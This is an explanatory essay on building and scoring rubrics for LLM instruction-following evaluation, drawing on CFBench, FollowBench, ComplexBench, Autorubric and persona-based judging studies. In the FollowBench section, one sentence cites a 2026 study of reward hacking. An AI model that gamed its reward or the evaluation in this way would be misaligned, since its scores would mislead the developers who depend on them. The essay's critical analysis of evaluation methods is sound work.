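After training the critic on these critiques, the researchers trained it again on its own mistakes. They took a critique with some wrong verdicts, replaced only the wrong parts, and trained the critic to prefer the corrected version. Training on pairs of whole critiques instead worked no better than skipping this second round.

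The critic's average F1 score on four benchmarks was 0.866, compared with 0.849 for OpenAI's o4-mini. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Wen and colleagues report that the critic also beats Gemini 3 Pro. o4-mini did better only on Multi-IF, which is also the only one of the four benchmarks where a program determines the correct verdicts. An evaluator could use the program for those constraints, so the critic's lower score there isn't much of a disadvantage.

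### One criterion at a time, or all at once?

The critic grades the whole list in one pass, as o3-mini does for AdvancedIF. *Autorubric*, free software for building evaluations, calls the judge separately for each criterion, because when a judge grades all the criteria together, its grade on one may affect its grades on the others. For example, it might mark a response as meeting a vegetarian requirement because the response is charming.

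Wen and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models as judges, giving them either the whole list of constraints or one constraint at a time. All three reasoning models did better with the whole list, and the other five did better with one constraint at a time. The differences were mostly small. o4-mini's average F1 was 0.849 with the list and 0.832 without it, while GPT-4.1's was 0.771 with the list and 0.794 without it. Wen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models can use the list to relate the constraints to each other. Making a separate call for each criterion costs more because the judge has to process the response again every time.

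*Autorubric* also lets the evaluator choose what kind of answer the judge gives:

- A binary criterion is either met or not.
- An ordinal criterion has ordered levels, such as "unclear", "somewhat clear" and "very clear".
- A nominal criterion has categories with no order, such as types of error.

A graded scale captures more information than a yes-or-no question. For example, "somewhat friendly" describes a polite but slightly stiff response better than yes or no. But it is harder for a judge to match the right level exactly. On 100 artificial conversations, Gemini 3 Flash gave the expected answer 87% of the time on a binary question about factual accuracy, and 38% to 58% of the time on four graded questions. On the graded questions, it was within one level of the expected answer at least 85% of the time. There was only one binary question, and it asked about something different from the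 graded ones, so these figures don't show that binary questions are better in general. Checking a fact may be easier than rating how natural a conversation sounds.

The judge can also answer "cannot assess". Suppose a response meets seven of the dinner criteria, but its curry calls for "your favourite curry paste". Some curry pastes contain peanuts, so the judge can't tell whether the dish is safe. The score depends on what the evaluator does with that verdict:

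| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Skip the criterion | 7/7 = 100% |
| Give half credit | 7.5/8 = 94% |
| Count it as not met | 7/8 = 88% |

By default, *Autorubric* skips criteria marked "cannot assess". That is fair when, for example, a missing attachment makes a question impossible to answer, but here it would give full marks to a recipe that might cause an allergic reaction. When safety is at stake, an evaluator should count "cannot assess" as a failure or rewrite the criterion, in this case to ask whether the response makes clear that the dish contains no peanuts.

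### What gets lost in the splitting

Grading one property at a time can miss how the parts of a response fit together. InFoBench's instruction about ten hotel reviews has eight criteria, on properties such as the number of reviews, the balance of positive and negative ones, and the summary at the end. None of them requires that the reviews could describe the same hotel. A response can get full marks even if one guest loves the beach and another complains that the hotel is in the middle of a desert.

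Splitting can also count one mistake several times. Three of those eight criteria concern the summary: whether there is one, whether it has two sentences, and whether it captures the main points. A response that leaves out the summary fails all three and scores the same as one with three unrelated faults. *TOWER* (2024) arranges InFoBench's questions in a tree to give them different weights, which could reduce this problem.

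Separate verdicts also give little information about trade-offs. Suppose a response is 205 words long and would meet the word limit without its final warning to check that the curry paste contains no peanuts. Most users with a peanut allergy would prefer to keep the warning, but the rubric favours the shorter response because its peanut criterion covers only the dishes. Weights can make avoiding peanuts count for more than meeting the word limit, but they don't help if no criterion gives credit for the warning.

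The most serious loss is any quality the criteria don't mention. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their questions don't cover truthfulness or harmlessness, and He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts that also test factual accuracy. In the kindergarten example, the teacher wanted jokes written as questions and answers that mention numbers up to ten, with about half involving fruit or vegetables. One joke from the model that followed the request better asks what has three apples and is happy, and answers, "A trio of tasty treats, isn't that just 3 to be happy about?" It has the right format, a number and a fruit, but it isn't funny and barely makes sense.

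Human ratings suggest that a rubric can miss qualities people value even when it works as intended. Microsoft AI's model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only a point apart on AdvancedIF. Microsoft AI also had people compare the two models' responses to 1,276 other tasks, and they too found almost no difference in instruction following. But they rated Microsoft AI's model better on conciseness and on style and tone, and preferred it overall in 49% of comparisons, against 45% for Claude. Users rarely ask for a concise response, so a rubric that only restates their instructions won't reward one.

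## Combining verdicts by constraint, by instruction and by priority

Once a judge has answered every question in a rubric, the evaluator must combine the answers into a score. As the dinner request showed, neither a plain average nor an all-or-nothing rule distinguishes a minor failure, such as a curt tone, from a serious one, such as peanuts in the noodles.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to make the score reflect this difference in *CFBench*. They complained that earlier benchmarks made grading feasible and objective but ignored the several perspectives from which a user might judge a response. Their benchmark, first released in August 2024, marks some requirements as more important than others and reports three scores.

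### From chat logs to 1,000 prompts

Zhang and colleagues started with 800,000 queries that people had typed into chatbot websites over six months, and added more than 300,000 examples from standard language-processing tasks. They reduced these to a list of constraint types in three steps:

1. They removed very long, very short and near-duplicate instructions, which left about 30,000.
2. GPT-4 extracted the individual constraints, about 5,000 of them unique.
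3. Three experts cut these to 1,000 and sorted them into ten categories.

| Category | Example | Uses in CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Include the word "beautiful" | 1,385 |
| Numerical | Write three sentences | 559 |
| Style | Write for a six-year-old | 413 |
| Format | Give the keywords in JSON | 411 |
| Linguistic | Use only lower-case English | 302 |
| Inverse | Don't discuss politics | 240 |
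| Contradictory | Write a four-line poem of 1,000 words | 227 |
| Situation | Answer as Confucius would | 214 |
| Example | Follow the pattern of the sample answers | 197 |
| Rule | Add 1 to every sum, so that 1 + 1 = 3 | 160 |

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts in Chinese, half from everyday situations and half from language-processing tasks. Language models made simpler questions harder by adding constraints, and annotators then reviewed and corrected the results. Although the kinds of constraint come from real users, a prompt may combine them in ways no user wanted.

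Each prompt has a rubric that divides its requirements into primary and secondary. One prompt is a request for an overview of the shooting of Donald Trump in July 2024. Its two primary requirements are that the response is about the shooting and that it covers points such as the cause and the impact. The six secondary requirements include giving the cause in JSON, staying under 500 words and ending with a short poem. GPT-4o scores the response 1 or 0 on each requirement.

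### Three scores

The constraint satisfaction rate (CSR) is the average share of requirements that a response meets. With m prompts, nᵢ requirements for prompt i, and sᵢⱼ equal to 1 if the response to that prompt meets requirement j:

CSR = (1/m) · Σᵢ [(1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ sᵢⱼ]

Unlike InFoBench's ratio, which pools all the criteria, CSR gives every prompt the same weight however long its rubric is.

The instruction satisfaction rate (ISR) is the share of responses that meet every requirement:

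ISR = (1/m) · Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The priority satisfaction rate (PSR) is the share of responses that pass a more lenient test. A response fails if it misses any primary requirement. Otherwise, the evaluator works out A, the share of secondary requirements it meets, and the response passes if

0.5 + 0.5A > 0.8

For the dinner request, suppose that vegetarian and peanut-free are primary, and that the time limit, bulleted list, word limit and tone are secondary:

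| Response | A | 0.5 + 0.5A | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misses only the friendly tone | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Contains peanuts | 1 | Primary failure | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Too slow to cook and too many words | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

Only PSR gives different scores to the curt response and the one with peanuts. CSR ranks the peanut response above the slow, wordy one. But PSR gives both of those responses 0, although the peanuts could cause an allergic reaction and the slow response would only delay dinner.

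The test amounts to requiring A to be greater than 0.6. If the supermarket requirement becomes a fifth secondary one, and a response misses both that and the tone, A is 3/5. The formula then gives exactly 0.8, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the response fails. The number of secondary requirements that a response can miss rises in steps:

| Secondary requirements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
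|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses allowed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

On average, a CFBench prompt has 4.24 requirements, of which 1.84 are primary and 2.4 are secondary. The priorities affect the result only when a prompt has at least three secondary requirements. With one or two, a response must meet them all to pass, so PSR is the same as ISR.

These steps also undermine one of Zhang and colleagues' conclusions. They found that the number of constraints affected PSR less consistently than ISR, and inferred that users become more tolerant of missed secondary requirements when there are many. The formula would produce this pattern whatever users thought, because it allows three misses out of eight and none out of two.

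### When the ranking depends on the score

These are CFBench results for six models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have replaced them, so the table is useful mainly for seeing how the scores behave:

| Model | CSR | ISR | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.908 | 0.699 | 0.783 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.890 | 0.648 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o | 0.886 | 0.653 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.853 | 0.581 | 0.672 |
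| ERNIE-4-Turbo | 0.851 | 0.561 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.609 | 0.211 | 0.297 |

DeepSeek-V3 beats GPT-4o on CSR and PSR but loses on ISR. The PSR and ISR gaps are each only five responses out of 1,000, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4-Turbo and ERNIE-4-Turbo, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, are a better example. ERNIE is 20 responses behind on ISR and 18 ahead on PSR. Subtracting ISR from PSR gives the share of responses that missed something but passed anyway, which is 12.9% for ERNIE and 9.1% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo got everything right more often, but when ERNIE missed something, it was more likely to be only something minor. A developer whose software needs every requirement met would prefer GPT-4-Turbo, while someone who wants a useful answer might prefer ERNIE. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 50 models, though, so a few reversals of this size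 may also be due to chance.

The choice of score changes the gaps between models more than their order. In *OctoBench*, a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 met 85.64% of constraints and MiniMax-M2.1 met 83.86%. *OctoBench* (2026) also reports the share of tasks in which each model met every constraint (ISR), and there Claude Opus 4.5 leads by 28.11% to 18.15%. The two scores rank Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in opposite orders, but the margins are tiny, and which of them has the higher ISR also depends on which of three model judges does the grading.

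Small differences in PSR have nonetheless featured in practical decisions. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and PPO, at the Chinese AI company Baichuan, where several of CFBench's makers work. GRPO scored 1.0% higher on PSR, a difference of about ten responses, and saved nearly half of the training resources that PPO needed. The saving is a much better reason to choose GRPO than the difference in PSR.

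Lin and colleagues also tested Baichuan's own model on CFBench. By PSR, it ranked sixth of eight models on the easier half of the prompts and third on the harder half. They credit this improvement largely to training on more heavily constrained instructions, but the way CFBench chose the harder prompts may also have helped. These were prompts on which several of ten selected models had done badly, which tends to lower those models' scores relative to any model outside the ten. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the ten and still came first and second, so the effect can't have been overwhelming.

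### Does PSR match people's judgements?

Zhang and colleagues checked PSR against three experts, who rated responses from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model, to 100 randomly chosen prompts. The kappa between the experts' ratings and PSR, with GPT-4o as judge, was 0.77. It was 0.60 when GPT-4o rated the responses directly, without the rubric.

This is good evidence for grading one requirement at a time, but it hardly tests the priorities. On the whole benchmark, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had an ISR of 0.391 and a PSR of 0.502, so the two scores would probably disagree on only about 11 of the 100 responses. To test the priorities, the researchers would need to calculate kappa for ISR from the same verdicts and see whether PSR's kappa was higher. The comparison also uses the experts' average rating, which hides any disagreement among them, and experts may not be satisfied by the same things as users.

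### Counting levels in FollowBench

An evaluator can also combine verdicts across several versions of a prompt. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with simple instructions and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. For example, "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990. The model answers each version separately.

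Jiang and colleagues report three scores. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint, like ISR, and the soft satisfaction rate is the share of constraints met, like CSR. The third score, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the first. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 scores 2 because it fails level 3.

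| GPT-4 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard satisfaction rate | 84.7% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
| Soft satisfaction rate | 84.7% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |

GPT-4's average CSL was 3.3, and Jiang and colleagues concluded that even the best models could follow only about three constraints. Their table doesn't support this, since GPT-4 met all five constraints on 61.9% of the level 5 prompts. They also found that when GPT-4 failed one level, it went on to fail all the later ones only 42.2% of the time, so many of its early failures were slips rather than signs that it had reached a limit.

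CSL also depends on the order of the constraints. If a model always broke the word limit in the dinner request but met the other four constraints, its CSL would be 0 if the word limit came first and 4 if it came last. FollowBench adds constraints to make the task harder and doesn't rank them by importance, so a low CSL doesn't mean the model failed something the user cared about.

The three scores can rank models differently here too. LLaMA2-Chat-13B had a lower average hard rate than Vicuna-13B (49.2% against 51.1%) and a lower average soft rate (56.4% against 60.8%), but a slightly higher CSL (2.2 against 2.1). Researchers, including Yoon and colleagues in a 2026 study of reward hacking, still use all three.

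### When one failure makes others irrelevant

Some requirements matter only if the response meets another one. Suppose a user asks for three dinners and a shopping list for the quickest. If the model writes a tidy, complete list for the wrong dinner, the response still gets credit for tidiness and completeness under a plain average of the verdicts.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, deal with this in their benchmark, ComplexBench. Each criterion q has a set of criteria, Dep(q), that it depends on. If r(q) is the judge's original verdict, the final verdict is

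r′(q) = r(q) · Π r(p), for every p in Dep(q)

If any criterion that q depends on gets a 0, q therefore gets a 0 too. The score is then the share of all criteria met, as in InFoBench.

One instruction is to introduce the *Mona Lisa* in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting contains no animal, so a response in English follows the wrong branch and fails every criterion that depends on choosing the right one.

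To test the rule, Wen and colleagues had people compare 500 pairs of responses and choose the better one or call a tie. The benchmark's scores agreed with people on 61.4% of pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it, a difference of about 20 pairs, so the rule seems to help slightly. When GPT-4 was asked to score responses from 1 to 10, its scores agreed with people on 51.2% of pairs.

The rule can be too harsh when an instruction sets several tasks in sequence, because every criterion for a later task depends on the earlier ones. Another of Wen and colleagues' examples asks for the year the *Mona Lisa* was created, then its background, then its impact. A response with the wrong year would get no credit for an excellent account of the painting's impact, even though the user could still learn a lot from it. InFoBench counted a missing summary three times because its criteria overlapped, and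 ComplexBench can also count one failure several times, by design.

For instructions with branches, an evaluator can instead ignore the constraints that don't apply. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this approach in a training reward. A response earns 2 points for accuracy if it meets every constraint that applies and loses 2 if it meets none, with partial credit in between.

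### Numerical weights

Two levels of priority are crude, so some rubrics give each criterion a numerical weight instead. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets built by AI agents on up to 129 criteria. The weights are based on inputs that finance experts chose, and they range from 0.08% for using the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. Even the largest weight may be too small, because a spreadsheet whose only fault is wrong final figures would still score almost 90%.

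*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a way to detect this problem. A panel of experts first decides which criteria are essential. The evaluator then calculates how much of the score a response can keep after failing just one of them:

failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight among the essential criteria)

If all six dinner constraints have equal weight, a response that includes peanuts but meets the other five constraints scores 83%. Giving the vegetarian and peanut constraints 40% each, and the other four 5% each, reduces this to 60%. With two essential criteria, weights can't bring the score below 50% for failing each one, because they can't both have more than half of the total weight. With five, the limit is 80%. Positive weights alone therefore can't make several requirements decisive at once, which is the main argument for a rule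 like PSR's that fails a response outright.

Weighting criteria also requires a method for choosing the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares criteria two at a time and decides which is more important. It sees each pair in both orders, and the procedure uses a separate label when the model's choice changes with the order. In a second round, the model checks its reasons and judges the pair again.

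Weighting and grouping criteria may not improve the scores much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how it weighted and grouped them, and found no consistent improvement. It concludes that designing good criteria matters more. That is a sensible priority for most evaluators, but the experiment compared ways of weighting and grouping criteria, so it doesn't show that PSR's rule of failing any response that misses a primary requirement is unnecessary.

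### Whose priorities?

CFBench's three scores are calculated from the same verdicts, so they can't correct the judge's mistakes. If the judge, GPT-4o, wrongly failed 3% of the requirements that responses meet, a perfect model tested on prompts with four requirements each would get a CSR of 0.97 and an ISR of about 0.89. PSR would also be about 0.89 if each prompt had two primary and two secondary requirements. Errors in the rubrics would also affect all three scores. Three inspectors reviewed 100 samples and rated 93% of the rubrics as high quality.

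The "perspectives" are also different ways of counting, not the views of different people. CFBench's annotators decide which requirements are primary, but how much a requirement matters may depend on the user's reasons for it. A user who is allergic to peanuts and one who dislikes them could type the same request. In the prompt about the Trump shooting, giving the cause in JSON is a secondary requirement, which makes sense for someone who wants to read about the event. For a developer whose software has to process the answer, broken JSON might make the whole response useless, but PSR would still pass it if it met both primary requirements and at least four of the six secondary ones.

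The threshold has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues set it at 0.8 based on the average satisfaction with responses that several users reported. An average can hide large differences. If half the users would accept two missed requirements and the other half would accept none, a rule that allows one missed requirement would suit neither group.

Some of this would be easy to fix. The verdicts don't depend on the priorities, so an evaluator can calculate PSR several times, with different primary requirements and thresholds, without running the judge again. A response with broken JSON might then pass under the reader's priorities and fail under the developer's, and the evaluator could report both results.

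## Judging one response for different kinds of user

Recalculating CFBench's priority score for another user changes how much each verdict counts but not the verdicts themselves, which sometimes should change too. Suppose the instructions for one of the three dinners include "make a roux and let it down with stock". An experienced cook will find this clear and pleasantly short, but a beginner won't know how to start, so the right answer to "Are the instructions easy to follow?" is different for each of them.

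An evaluator can represent such users with personas, which are written profiles of kinds of user. The method usually has four steps:

1. Write a profile for each kind of user, using invented details, a survey or a real person's past conversations.
2. Give the profile to the model judge, rewrite the prompt as that user would have put it, or do both.
3. Collect a separate verdict for each persona.
4. Combine the verdicts into one score, or report them apart.

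The choice in step 2 changes what the evaluation tests. If only the judge sees the profile, the evaluation tests whether a response suits a beginner who never mentioned being one. If the prompt also says "I've never cooked before", it tests whether the model adapts when told.

### What an average hides

Suppose a judge scores two responses to the dinner request out of 10 for three personas:

| | Experienced cook | Busy parent | Beginner | Mean |
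|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A: terse recipes | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Response B: every step explained | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Responses A and B have the same mean score, although A is close to useless for the beginner. Comparing their lowest scores, 3 and 7, would reveal this. But ranking by the lowest score alone would also put B above a response that scored 10, 10 and 6, which many evaluators would consider better. It would also let a single misjudged verdict decide the result, and this risk grows with the number of personas.

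A plain mean assumes that each persona stands for the same number of users. If 60% of users are beginners and the rest are like the other two personas, response A averages 5.4. If only 10% are beginners, it averages 8.4. Response B averages 7 either way.

Reporting a separate score for each kind of user also lets a developer avoid choosing one response for everyone. A chatbot that can identify the kind of user could give response A to the first two users and response B to the beginner, for an average score of 8.3.

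### Four kinds of programmer

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) began by studying "vibe-testing", the informal way many people compare models. In their survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, 82% had tested a model this way, and 86% said they had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The most common standards for judging a response were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with the person's own way of working (41%). The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In both sources, people adapted the prompts they tried as well as the standards they judged by.

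Itzhak and colleagues automated both the writing of prompts and the judging of answers for four personas they wrote themselves. They took 100 short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and had a model rewrite each one as the persona might have asked it. Two models then answered. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, model judges compared the two answers on seven qualities, such as clarity and tone, with weights from 1 to 5 that depended on the persona.

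These are the shares of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model:

| Persona | What the profile asks for | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner Student | Very clear, well-explained code | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate Learner | A correct solution, with clarifications | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI Researcher | Efficient code that is easy to modify | 8% | 10% | 43% |
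| Advanced Developer | Concise answers with minimal guidance | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the original-prompt column, all four personas have the same problems, and only the judges' instructions and weights differ. GPT-5.1's mean win rate across the personas is 26%. Someone who saw only that figure would choose GPT-OSS-20B for everyone, including the advanced developers, for whom GPT-5.1 won nine times out of ten. Correctness explains very little of these results, because both models solved about 94% of the original problems. When the researchers read the responses, they found that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like ones.

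GPT-5.1 did far better for the beginner when the rewritten prompt described what the beginner wanted. The model could explain its code well enough but didn't by default. A developer whose users don't know to ask for explanations should therefore pay more attention to the original-prompt column.

The persona also changed the winner when GPT-5.1 was compared with GPT-4o. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 9% of comparisons for the beginner and 88% for the advanced developer. With personalised prompts, it won at least 77% for every persona. The effect was much smaller for two Qwen3 models of different sizes.

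Longer prompts don't seem to be the main cause. Adding only a word or so, such as "simple" for the beginner or "efficient" for the advanced developer, moved GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16% and from 91% to 84%, the same directions as the full rewriting did.

The choice of judge is a more serious problem. The two models being compared, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also two of the three judges. When Itzhak and colleagues counted only the third judge's votes, the results on the original prompts barely changed. But on the personalised prompts, GPT-5.1's win rate fell from 43% to 20% for the researcher and from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer. So it's unclear which model is better for an advanced developer who states their preferences.

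Six graduate students also compared responses on behalf of the beginner and the advanced developer. On the original prompts, they gave the same overall verdict as the model judges 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). On the eight personalised comparisons, they agreed with the judges 50% of the time and with each other only 40% of the time. Several said they had skimmed the longer responses. Itzhak and colleagues reasonably call the personalised results inconclusive. The study also left out GPT-OSS-20B, so it doesn't directly test the results in the table.

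Two further profiles, which the researchers drew from public material, show how an invented persona can mislead. For a beginner who posted on Reddit, GPT-5.1 won 4% of comparisons on the original prompts, much like the invented beginner. For the YouTube coding channel *Fireship*, it won 28%, compared with 91% for the invented advanced developer. The channel's profile combines expertise with a liking for simple, tutorial-style explanations, while the invented profile assumes that experts want brevity. (The test used only 25 problems, and a channel that explains code to an audience may not show what its maker wants from an assistant.)

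### A panel of synthetic users

In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used personas to grade interfaces, such as dashboards and sign-up forms, that models generate from a written instruction. They gave 500 instructions to 14 models, which produced 7,000 screenshots. Five people rated each screenshot from 1 to 5 on understanding, trust, usability, control and transparency.

For each instruction, the automated panel uses five personas from a pool of 1,000, and the same five rate all 14 models' versions. Each persona has a personality profile, demographic details and answers to questions about each of the five qualities. Wu and colleagues call these answers evidence, and the judge has to keep its ratings consistent with them. The answers are meant to constrain the ratings more than a label such as "low agreeableness", which can justify almost any rating. For example, a high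 rating for control is difficult to reconcile with an earlier answer complaining about apps that make it hard to undo a mistake. But "evidence" is too strong a term, because the answers come from synthetic personas, not real people.

After the first ratings, the judge sees the other personas' ratings and reasons and may revise its own. Its instructions make more agreeable and more anxious personas easier to persuade. The final score is a weighted average, in which each persona's weight is proportional to

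1 + 0.5 · expertise + 0.5 · representativeness

Expertise and representativeness each range from 0 to 1, so one persona can count at most twice as much as another. Expertise combines technical literacy with experience in the field. Representativeness reflects how well the persona matches the interface's intended use and how often the persona uses such products.

Even this mild weighting can change a response's score. If the experienced cook and the busy parent in the earlier table got full marks on both quantities and the beginner got none, response A would score (2 × 9 + 2 × 9 + 3) / 5 = 7.8, and response B would still score 7. Giving experts more weight makes it easier to overlook a struggling beginner, unless the beginner's representativeness offsets this.

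With Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying judge throughout, the methods compared with human ratings as follows:

| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no persona | 0.716 | 0.435 |
| Average of five differently worded prompts, no personas | 0.789 | 0.277 |
| Five personas, no evidence | 0.811 | 0.196 |
| Five personas with evidence | 0.891 | 0.121 |
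| The same, with discussion and weighting | 0.922 | 0.110 |

Averaging several ratings contributed more to the improvement than Wu and colleagues suggest. They credit the improvement overwhelmingly to personas and evidence and only marginally to averaging, but averaging five prompts with no personas achieved about a third of the full panel's gain in correlation and almost half of its reduction in error. Personas without evidence did only slightly better than this on correlation, and adding the evidence raised it considerably more. Discussion and weighting raised the correlation a little further but barely reduced the error.

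The human score for each screenshot is the average of five people's ratings. The panel's high correlation with these scores therefore shows that it predicts an average well, but not that a persona with low technical literacy rates interfaces as people with low technical literacy do.

Wu and colleagues ranked the 14 models separately for personas with high and low technical literacy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85 overall but only 0.70 on control, and some models moved by up to six places. The researchers describe this as disagreement between groups of users, but the users are all synthetic. The models' overall scores also ranged only from 3.45 to 3.73, so a small change in score could move a model several places.

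Discussion helps a panel produce one score but removes some of the disagreement that the panel is supposed to reveal. It cut the average spread of ratings within a panel by 53%, and 43% of panels ended in complete agreement. An evaluator who wants to know which users an interface fails should use the ratings from before the discussion, as Wu and colleagues did when they compared groups.

### Inferring a persona from earlier conversations

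An evaluator can build a profile from what a real user has said instead of inventing a user. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. Their WildChat UserEval covers 100 ChatGPT users with at least ten recorded conversations each. They set aside each user's last five conversations and gave OpenAI's o3 model the user's messages from the earlier ones. The model then listed up to five of that user's preferences for how an assistant responds.

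The model under test then answered each message in the last five conversations. For each message, o3 compared the new answer with ChatGPT's original and judged which better fit the persona, which better followed the request (without using the persona), and which this user would prefer overall.

In a sample of 5,000 users, Jin and colleagues found that preferences often split:

| Quality | More common preference | Less common preference | No clear preference |
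|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Expert: 59.8% | Suitable for beginners: 24.1% | 16.1% |
| Length | Expansive: 49.9% | Concise: 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Tone | Serious: 84.5% | Casual: 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structure | Structured: 77.1% | Free-form: 9.1% | 13.8% |

A model that always wrote long answers would suit half of these users and annoy more than a third of them.

Keeping the three verdicts separate can also reveal a trade-off between fitting a persona and following the request. Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model on rewrites of answers that users had found unsatisfactory. When they gave it a persona, its win rate on fitting the persona rose from 54.6% to 62.5%, but its win rate on following the request fell from 45.5% to 44.5%. With a persona, Llama without this training gained 1.6 points on the first measure and lost 1.4 on the second, and its overall win rate fell from 32.5% to 31.3%.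 These losses are small and may be due to chance, though both models got worse at following the request.

A profile inferred like this can reflect what a task called for rather than what the person likes. Someone who uses ChatGPT mainly for cover letters will appear to want a formal tone, even if they would prefer a relaxed answer about dinner. This may partly explain the 84.5% in the table. Jin and colleagues noticed that some users wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice, a difference that could easily be lost in a list of five points.

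The evaluation is also partly circular when the tested model receives a persona, because that persona and the judge's come from the same conversations. If both personas are wrong about the user in the same way, the model gets credit for the mistake. In the human check, ten recruits preferred the two main trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but they hadn't written the messages themselves, so their preferences don't rule this out.

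### Knowing when the profile should count

Even with an accurate profile, a judge has to decide which parts of it apply. A peanut allergy matters when the user asks for dinner ideas, but not when they ask for a film. Preferences also change. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who first insists on online-only options and later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones. A response that still rules out in-person options relies on an outdated preference.

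The benchmark has 403 such scenarios, each with one response that uses the history properly and one with a deliberate mistake. The judge reads the whole history and one response, then decides whether the response uses the user's information properly, too little or too much. Two people did the same for 100 of the scenarios:

| Judge | Recognised too little use | Recognised too much use | Wrongly flagged a proper response |
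|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |

Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but left its individual results out of the public version, so the best judge reported may not be the best they tested.

The judge models struggled most with responses that ignored user information they should have used. On the full benchmark, they labelled 26.6% of these responses as using too much of the user's information. A developer who acted on those labels would make the model use even less of it. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history raised the four judges' overall recognition of errors by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, so finding the information wasn't the main difficulty.

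However, the people recognised only 56.3% of the responses that used too much information, and two of the models recognised more. The people may have missed the mistakes in the other responses or not minded them. When the same two people decided how much each piece of information should influence the answer, their agreed decisions matched the benchmark's labels 86.3% of the time, so some of the labels are debatable.

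The judges picked the proper response 89% of the time when they saw it side by side with the faulty one. When they scored each response separately, the proper one got the higher score in only 63% of pairs, and most of the rest were ties. This supports the use of pairwise comparisons in WildChat UserEval and the programming study. But the two responses in each pair differed by one deliberate mistake, whereas ordinary responses can differ in several ways at once. A comparison also can't show whether the better response is good enough for the user.

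*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in an older judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three people graded 100 conversations between an assistant and a simulated user. The judge's average agreement with them (kappa) was 0.78 on whether the assistant completed the task and 0.52 on how well it adapted to the user. The scales probably explain some of that drop, since the first question was yes-or-no and the second had four levels. But the people used the same scales, and their agreement with each other fell only from 0.87 to 0.75.

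### Simulated users and real ones

In most of these checks, people judged responses on someone else's behalf. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones directly, although the users held conversations and didn't grade them. It used τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order, and a language model normally plays the customer.

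The researchers ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of the six possible success rates from 0% to 100%, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer instead. Most groups had about 40 people, who each attempted four tasks. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and it also played the customer in the simulated runs.

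| Customers | Tasks completed | Average gap from simulated customers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% | |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

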